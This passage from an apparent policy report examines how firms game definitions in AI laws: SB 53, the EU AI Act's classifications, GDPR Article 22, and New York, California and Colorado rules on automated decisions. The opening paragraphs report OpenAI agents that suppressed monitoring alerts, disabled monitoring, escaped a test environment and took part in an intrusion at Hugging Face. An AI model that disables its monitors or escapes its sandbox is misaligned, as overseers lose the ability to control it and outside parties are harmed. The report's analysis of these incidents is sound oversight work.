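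An event OpenAI reported in October fits the fourth kind better. Agents that the company was using internally, rather than testing, had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the company had to tell the state. The public cannot check whether OpenAI told the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

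OpenAI had no duty to report the July intrusion because the legislature had decided that most losses of control need not be reported unless somebody dies or is hurt. This is a gap in the law rather than gaming by OpenAI, which did not redesign its models, change their description or move the test elsewhere to stay outside the definition. The company published an account of the intrusion and, according to a spokesperson, contacted law enforcement.

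California had considered a broader rule in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The intrusion would probably have qualified. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that the law was strong, but by September he was saying that the original draft should have become law.

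Companies helped narrow SB 53, California's AI safety law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them. OpenAI's part is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, writes that the company lobbied against the bill, while Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53 by name. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has asked California to widen the law. Lobbying can be more effective than gaming at keeping a company's conduct out of a rule, but it happens in public and legislators can refuse.

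The gap also limits what California can learn. The legislature wanted SB 53 to give officials evidence about risks before a disaster, and incidents in which nobody gets hurt are the most useful for that. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out the law, concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

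### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The lawsuit also alleges that before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

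California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than under SB 53, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance claim asks the court to treat OpenAI's testing as something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Lawyers have long used such claims against polluters.

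The likely reason is that these older laws fit what happened. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, publish and report things, and it did not require OpenAI to report this intrusion. Its ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework, and has the good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge the testing itself and any business statement that was likely to deceive the public, without having to show that 50 people might have died. The amount of compute OpenAI used to train the models, some of which it had never released, does not matter either.

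The state is probably not suing mainly for money. It asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The penalty could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more to the company than either penalty.

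OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

General laws of this kind are difficult to game because they contain no number to stay below and no label to avoid. As with other standards, though, a developer cannot know in advance exactly what counts as an unfair way to test a model, and the state acted only after the harm. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out also has some force. A company that discloses its incidents gives prosecutors material for a lawsuit, while one that has lost control of its models and kept quiet may face nothing. Unless the law also requires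 competitors to report, a successful lawsuit could make companies less willing to disclose.

### Which models count as open source

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it matters mainly for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

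Meta has long called its Llama models open source. Anyone can download the weights, but under the licence, companies must ask Meta for permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, says restrictions like this disqualify Llama. Meta has replied that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that the older definitions do not suit today's models.

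The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it could not qualify for the exemption even if Meta called it open source. The version with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model of that size, whether the provider has to write the documentation depends on how "open source" is defined.

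The European Commission's 2025 guidelines reject Meta's position on the main point. Restrictions that disqualify a licence include limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on passing the model on, and conditions that depend on how many users a company has, such as the 700-million clause. The provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. A licence may still require users to credit the developer and may contain proportionate safety restrictions on specific dangerous uses.

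The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, also does not let people living in the EU or companies based there use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A licence with that exclusion can hardly count as allowing free use under an EU law. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation when it withheld an earlier multimodal model in 2024. Withholding a model is a real change of behaviour, though probably not one that EU lawmakers wanted.

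The dates suggest that Meta did not adopt its "open source" label to game the AI Act. The 700-million clause first appeared with Llama 2 in July 2023, months before EU negotiators agreed on the Act's final text, and was obviously aimed at a few giant competitors. If Meta had wanted the exemption above all, it would have dropped the clause. Until the guidelines came out, this was an honest disagreement about what "open source" meant, even if the broader meaning was good for Meta's reputation.

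The guidelines make that defence harder to use. The Court of Justice could still adopt a wider definition, but a provider that now claims the exemption for a licence with a limit on users knows that the regulator disagrees. A provider that keeps the restriction and skips the documentation is relabelling, while removing the restriction would provide the openness that the exemption was meant to reward.

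## Classification of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Providers initially decide for themselves whether their AI systems are "high-risk", a choice much like Meta's over "open source". Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The duties for most other systems are far lighter, so the "high-risk" label is a characteristic notch in Slemrod's sense.

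### The steps of Article 6

Article 6 of the AI Act contains the test. A provider can work through it in this order:

1. Check that the software is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Other software is outside the Act.
2. Check whether the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover things like toys, lifts and medical devices. If so, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product, the system is high-risk and has no exemptions.
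3. Otherwise, compare the system's intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III. If none matches, the system is not high-risk.
4. If a use matches, check whether the system profiles people. If it does, it is high-risk.
5. If it does not, check whether it only performs one of four limited kinds of task. If so, it is exempt. If not, it is high-risk.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the uses listed under each area count as high-risk. In employment, for instance, the list includes systems for choosing between job applicants, but not systems that answer new employees' questions about company policy.

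Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The rule in step 4 applies only to listed uses, so a music service that guesses a listener's taste is not high-risk. Within those uses, the rule applies no matter whom the system profiles. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the example of a system that checks a company's hiring decisions against its past pattern. Such a system could be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

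The four exemptions are meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision. The table gives examples adapted from the draft guidelines.

| Exemption | Probably exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Marks documents as useful or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Offers a substantially different decision |
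| Detecting patterns in decisions | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Shows an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends a decision in a particular case |

The Commission writes that a system meeting any one of these conditions needs no separate risk assessment. But it also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, bearing in mind that the system should not materially influence the outcome. These instructions can conflict. The Commission would probably exempt a tool that spots incomplete immigration forms so that officials can send them back, but an applicant whose form comes back late may miss a deadline.

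### One hiring tool under two descriptions

Suppose a company has written software that reads CVs. It can copy each applicant's education and experience into a database and score how well the applicant fits a job. The company could sell it as a tool either for organising CVs or for finding the best candidates.

| Step | "Organises CVs" | "Finds the best candidates" |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated product? | No | No |
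| Use listed in Annex III? | Yes, analysing job applications | Yes, evaluating candidates |
| Profiles people? | No, it copies facts without judging them | Yes, it evaluates each person's fitness for the job |
| Exemption? | Narrow procedural or preparatory task | None available |
| Result | Not high-risk, but the company must document and register it | High-risk |

Hiring software goes from exempt to high-risk when it starts to evaluate applicants. The Commission gives a CV database as an example of an exempt system, though it calls the task "procedural" but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Its first example of a high-risk hiring tool produces scores and lists such as the "top 5 candidates".

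The database's search function is harder to classify. The Commission treats a database that recruiters can search as exempt, but in another example it classifies a system as high-risk when it returns a shortlist of people who match criteria such as years of experience. Either system could search 300 CVs for people with five years' experience and return a shortlist of 12. The company could probably defend the exemption for a plain search that lists matches alphabetically. If the software puts the "most relevant" people at the top, it is ranking them, and the exemption becomes hard to defend.

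Other hiring tools change category because of one function. Software that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications is high-risk. The category can also depend on who uses the tool. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside Annex III if the jobseeker controls it and nobody else sees the results, but an employment agency's tool that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, even if the matching software is the same.

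### Disclaimers and narrow purpose statements

A company selling CV software can't avoid high-risk classification just by saying in the manual that the software "organises CVs". Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation together. The European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes them. A disclaimer will not help the company if it leaves the software's scoring function on and its sales video shows a recruiter ranking applicants.

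If a provider's materials present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would also take the system's purpose to include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A general office assistant that can rank CVs could therefore be high-risk even if its provider never mentioned hiring.

This prevents providers from gaining by being vague, but a court might not accept it. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse separately. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

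A provider that does not intend its software for hiring can probably keep it out of Annex III, even if the software could rank applicants, by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials and doing nothing to promote that use. Under Article 25, a customer that then adapts the software for hiring takes on the provider's duties.

That rule puts the duties on whoever created the risk, but it also rewards a provider for ruling out hiring uses in writing and not asking what its customers do. The European Parliament and Council's "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July. The amended text normally requires a provider to give technical documentation and other help to a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one, but not if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should do so. The customer may then be responsible for a system that it cannot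 properly document.

Sales records could help an investigator tell an honest exclusion from gaming. If most paying customers are recruitment agencies, the provider probably knew the software was for recruitment.

### Human review and split systems

Adding a human reviewer does not remove the high-risk label. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human review counts only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool sorts job applicants into low, medium and high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but the tool's ratings heavily influence who advances, so the tool is high-risk under the Act.

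Under the Commission's draft, a tool that recommends rejecting applicants would be high-risk however carefully an official read the applications. The classification also doesn't depend on whether a machine makes the final decision, whereas the EU's data-protection rule on automated decisions does. OPM's advice to American agencies was nearly the opposite of the draft, because it let an official's independent review keep a hiring tool out of the high-impact class.

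The European test is harder to game because the regulator does not need to find out what reviewers do. Its disadvantage is that an employer whose staff read every application gets the same label as one whose staff approve the tool's list without reading it.

The Commission also tries to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts. Suppose the CV company sold three modules, one to extract skills, one to compare them with the job and one to sort the results. The extraction module might be exempt by itself. But if the modules' combined output materially influenced hiring decisions, the Commission would treat all three as a single system and the exemption would no longer apply. It would do the same with AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to Niedernhausen's split planning contract.

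A module linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and does not supply that system with outputs that materially influence individual decisions. Providers and regulators are likely to disagree about whether a module meets these conditions, since almost any preparatory tool contributes something to a later decision.

### Gas boilers and toys

The provider's description of an AI system has less effect on its classification when the system is part of a regulated product. A system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The provider chooses what purpose to state, but changing the description doesn't change what happens when the system fails.

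The European Commission illustrates this with an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The system's purpose is to save energy rather than to provide safety, but it is still a safety component if the appliance is built so that a failure of the system could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A system that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill. The law firm William Fry notes that the same reasoning applies to lift doors, lane assistance in cars and crop spraying.

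A manufacturer could avoid the high-risk label by adding an independent valve that cuts off the gas whenever combustion becomes dangerous. Even if it did this only to get the lighter rule, the appliance would be safer. Calling the system an "eco mode" would not reduce the danger.

To be high-risk, the system must also belong to a product that requires assessment by an outside body. Some EU laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow official technical standards. A toy maker that follows these standards might therefore argue that its talking robot is not "required" to undergo outside assessment, so the AI inside cannot be high-risk.

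The Act's literal wording gives this argument some support. The Commission rejects it on the grounds that the option lets the manufacturer choose a procedure, not a risk class. It relies on the preamble to the EU's new toy safety law, which takes this position on toys, and applies the same reasoning to machinery. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft may cover more AI in regulated products than businesses had assumed, and that the exemptions for Annex III systems may be narrower than many providers expect.

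The Omnibus supports the Commission on both examples. It added a paragraph to Article 6 saying that systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety are not safety components. The next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the combustion system is still a safety component. The European Parliament and Council also let makers of products with high-risk AI keep checking those products themselves if they follow standards that also cover the AI Act's requirements. That permission would be pointless if self-checking took the AI out of the high-risk class.

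The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. A product no longer counts if it needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Machinery will get its AI requirements through the EU's machinery law rather than directly from the AI Act.

The draft guidelines predate these changes and need revising. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

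### The dispute over registration

A provider that relies on one of the four exemptions must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market. According to the European Commission, the document should explain what the system is for, why Annex III covers it, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

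In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement for exempt systems but keep the documentation requirement, as part of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, Morrison Foerster welcomed this as relief from a disproportionate burden on systems that pose no significant risk. Some of these systems are trivial, and the public would learn little from a register full of them. The Commission's examples include a tool that schedules job interviews and one that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their applications.

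This argument relies solely on the provider's judgment that its system poses no significant risk, and the register exists partly so that others can check that judgment. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in January 2026, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 1/2026* (2026). They called public registration essential for transparency and accountability, according to Digital Policy Alert. There is also a practical reason to keep registration, since an authority can ask for a provider's reasoning only if it knows that the system exists.

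The Council and the Parliament both restored the registration duty during the negotiations, the law firm A&O Shearman reported, and it remains in the final regulation. To reduce the burden, lawmakers removed two items from the registration form: a brief summary of the provider's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and a list of the countries where the system is available.

The summary of the provider's reasons was probably the most useful item on the form for anyone looking for doubtful classifications. The entry still gives the system's purpose and the exemption claimed, so a researcher could count the hiring tools whose providers claim they perform narrow procedural tasks, but could not see the reasons for those claims. National authorities can still demand the full document.

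A bigger weakness is that registration applies only to providers that admit Annex III covers their system. If the CV company decides that its product is for "document management", not recruitment, it has no exemption to document and nothing to register. New York has the same problem with AI developers that conclude they are not large. A provider that wants to avoid attention is therefore better off denying that its system is on the list than openly claiming an exemption.

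If authorities learn of a possible misclassification, they can evaluate the system, order the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified it to circumvent them. The order does not depend on the provider's motive, but this fine seems to. The EU's ban on splitting public contracts, by contrast, does not require proof of motive. A motive test protects providers that make honest mistakes, but authorities may struggle to prove that a misclassification was deliberate.

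### Early studies and late duties

Nobody yet knows how often providers misclassify their systems. No provider has to justify its classification to an authority until the high-risk duties start, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

In the best-known study, from 2023, the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

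These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because negotiators agreed on the four exemptions only at the end of that year. They measure how unclear the draft law was, not gaming, since the people sorting the systems gained nothing from choosing the lighter label. Providers do gain from it, so the notch model predicts that they would call most of the doubtful 40% not high-risk. A researcher could test this by giving the same descriptions to providers and independent lawyers and comparing their labels.

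The first visible avoidance of the high-risk duties may come from their start dates. The duties will not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless the provider later significantly changes its design. According to the Omnibus's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to qualify for this exemption. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk duties, while a competitor that starts a day later must comply from its first sale. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, 2 August 2030.

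If Slemrod is right that people change the timing of transactions most readily, many hiring tools and credit-scoring systems will go on sale in the autumn of 2027. Their providers will then have a reason to call every later change minor, or to put off improvements that would count as significant, including ones that would make the systems safer.

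## Rules that apply only when a machine makes the decision

Several laws protect people only when a machine makes, or nearly makes, a decision about them. An organisation can avoid such a law by putting a person into the process. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, by contrast, a hiring tool can stay high-risk even if a person formally reviews its output.

Suppose a lender's software accepts or rejects 480 loan applications a day, and a law lets applicants contest "solely automated" refusals. The lender hires a clerk to confirm each result. The clerk has one minute per application in an eight-hour day, so the outcomes stay the same. If the lender hired ten clerks and let them overrule the software, each application would get ten minutes and some outcomes would change. The lender could say in both cases that a person decides, but hiring one clerk games the rule, because only the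 larger staff gives applicants the human judgment that the rule was meant to encourage.

### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, it must provide safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision.

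The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

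The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not make either company explain the score to her. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court said that treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

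The Court therefore held that the score was a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. It dealt with "solely automated" in one paragraph, since software had produced the score. On the score's effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that calculates it has already made a decision under Article 22, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

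This result depends on the factual finding about how lenders behave, as a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A bank that often lends to people with low scores, after looking at their income and savings, would probably not be drawing strongly on the score. The finding also does not by itself show that the score determines the outcome, because if the score is accurate, a careful loan officer who examined every file would also refuse most people with low scores. Showing this would require evidence of what the bank does when the score is wrong.

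The Court's reasoning applies less clearly when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. The risk of circumvention is the same, since an employer could have a recruiter approve its own software's rankings. But the employer would hold all the information about the ranking, so the applicant would not face one company that made the decision and another that held the information. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

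### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring and promotion software since July 2023. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received certain notices. The definition, quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, covers software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

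The city's rules narrowed "substantially assist" to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and experience 25%, the tool is covered. Changing the weights to 35%, 35% and 30% takes the tool out of scope because the score no longer outweighs the interview, although many of the same people would get the jobs.

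For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as job applicants would, for the audit reports and notices that the law requires. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Another count, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

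These numbers show that an applicant could rarely find an audit, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. Any of the other 373 employers might have been in one of these positions:

- It used no automated tool to fill jobs in the city.
- It used a tool but gave other criteria at least as much weight, so the law did not apply.
- It used a covered tool and ignored the law.
- It decided that its tool was not covered, on a reading that the city or a court might reject.

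All four look the same from outside. The law gives employers so much discretion over whether it covers them that a missing audit cannot prove a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". To tell the four apart, an investigator would need to know which software each employer used and what its recruiters did with the output.

The audits that employers did publish may be a misleading sample too. Each audit reports an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning threshold in American discrimination cases. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also had more reason to conclude that the law did not cover them.

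The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later audited how the city enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). His December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one.

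The 17 potential violations found among 32 companies make it harder to believe that every employer without a posted audit had nothing to disclose. But the violations were unconfirmed, and the sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole city. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. An employer that wrongly decided the law did not apply to it would have done neither.

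No one has measured how many New York employers added a person to the process, or changed the weights, to avoid Local Law 144. Commenters on California's rules alleged that businesses had used minimal human involvement to avoid it. The law's wording makes that plausible, but neither the student study nor the state audit establishes it.

### How California's rule shrank

California's privacy regulator narrowed its test before any business had to comply. Its December 2023 draft, reproduced by the software company Syrenis, covered technology that made decisions or was used to "facilitate human decisionmaking". The formal proposal of November 2024 required the technology to "substantially facilitate" a decision, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor.

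The final version of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rule covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". If a recruiter reads each CV but relies mainly on a software score, the final rule probably does not cover the software, although the November 2024 proposal would have.

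The rule tries to exclude review by a clerk who has one minute per file. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to accept a written protocol in place of a review of each result, and to require only "necessary" rather than "relevant" information. The agency refused, according to its replies to public comments in *FSOR Appendix B*, and added that analysing an output includes spending the time and resources needed to do it.

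A coalition of unions and advocacy groups objected that an employer could still "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that its software did not replace human judgment (EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking*). The agency replied that a business cannot do this, because using covered technology without following the rules would violate the law. That is correct, but it does not address the coalition's main complaint, which was about detection. An employer that considers its software outside the rule does not notify anyone, and neither does a New York AI developer that concludes it is not large.

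Another part of the regulations may help because it applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) notes that businesses must still assess the privacy risks of certain profiling based on systematic observation of job applicants, students and workers. But each year the business sends the agency only basic information, such as how many assessments it has done, and it keeps the full report unless the agency or the Attorney General asks for it.

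The agency handled one possible loophole well. After it deleted the term "artificial intelligence" from the regulations, a commenter worried that companies would call their algorithms AI to claim an exemption. The agency answered that the rule covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, whatever its name. Likewise, the rule exempts ordinary tools, such as spreadsheets, only if they don't replace human decision-making.

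The narrower definitions reduced the number of businesses the rules cover. According to the coalition, agency staff estimated in May 2025 that only 10% of the businesses under California's privacy act would have to follow the rules on automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the number of businesses under the act at 52,326, so about 5,200 would be affected. The agency had also shortened the list of significant decisions, removing insurance, criminal justice and other areas, so the change from "facilitate" to "replace" does not account for the whole reduction.

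The coalition inferred that the rules would protect fewer than 10% of these businesses' workers. That does not follow. Large companies may be more likely to automate decisions, so a tenth of the businesses could employ far more than a tenth of the workers.

### The case for a narrow test

Business groups had good reasons to want a narrower rule. Some commenters feared that even the revised text would cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and software that calculates routine bonuses. If a law covers everything that helps a person decide, applicants may receive so many notices that they stop reading them. A narrow test also gives employers a reason to have a competent person make the decision, which is often what the public wants.

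The estimated first-year cost of the whole package fell from about $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), though part of the drop came from lighter cybersecurity audits. Privacy World reports a saving of 83% for automated decisions alone. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, also argued that an agency with a privacy mandate had no authority to require policies and training to ensure that companies' tools worked as intended and did not discriminate.

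The agency's impact statement puts a dollar value on reduced cybercrime but not on fairer or more accurate decisions about people, so readers cannot use it to judge whether these savings from the narrower test outweigh what consumers lost. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, worried that staff had pared the draft "to the bone", possibly weakening consumer protection (Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025)).

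The argument that a narrow test is clearer is only partly convincing. Such a test is easy to apply when software rejects applicants with no person involved. When a person is involved, the business has to judge whether their review is good enough, and several commenters who liked the narrower definition still found "human involvement" too vague. Under a broader test, the business would have to judge how much the output mattered, which is not obviously harder.

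### Colorado's broader wording

Colorado's first law on high-risk AI, passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, including those merely capable of altering the outcome. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that President Trump criticised the law in an executive order in December 2025, and that an AI developer challenged it in court in April 2026 with the Justice Department's support. Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

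The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when an output "materially influences" a decision in areas such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This is narrower than the 2024 wording, which required only that the output be capable of altering the outcome. But it is much broader than California's test, since a recruiter who carefully reviews a ranking may still be influenced by it.

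Colorado instead makes human review one of the company's duties, and having a reviewer does not by itself exempt the company from the others. After an unfavourable decision, a person can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

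| Law | What the machine must do | Can genuine human review take a tool outside the law? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Make the decision alone; a score can count if a lender draws strongly on it | Yes |
| New York City | Produce an output that stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules another conclusion | Yes, if the output does none of these |
| California | Replace human decision-making, fully or substantially | Yes |
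| Colorado | Produce an output that is more than trivial and affects the outcome | Only if the output no longer affects the outcome |

The Colorado law leaves room for relabelling instead. It excludes a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. Suppose software condenses each CV into three sentences, and one summary ends with "limited leadership experience". The vendor can call this a summary, but it is also an assessment, and a recruiter with 200 summaries to read may rely on it. Another exclusion covers summaries only if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. The exclusion quoted above has no such condition, so a company would prefer to rely on it.

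Colorado's new law also drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Holland & Knight. Companies now mainly have to give notice, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days, keep records, and offer correction and human review. In the notch model, lighter duties give companies less reason to avoid a law, so more companies may admit that Colorado's law covers them, though each will have to do less.

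Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Colorado's law takes effect on the same day unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Many large employers recruit in both states with the same software. If they notify applicants in Colorado but not in California, researchers can see how much the wording of the two states' rules matters.

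## Ways to protect AI definitions against gaming

Legislators who expect companies to work around a definition can write it so that companies gain nothing from a particular move. No single protection blocks all four moves, and most protections place some burden on honest companies near the definition's boundary.

### Clauses against splitting

American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Customers who wanted to avoid the reports made several smaller deposits, which lawyers call structuring. The law therefore requires banks to add together the cash transactions they know one person has made on the same day, whatever the reason for them. Since 1986, it has also been a crime to break up a transaction to avoid a report.

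A ban on splitting payments to avoid a report is harder to apply than a rule that adds the payments together, because prosecutors must prove why the defendant split them. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. After learning that the casino would report a large cash payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that splitting the payments this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, but prosecutors must still show that a defendant meant to avoid the report.

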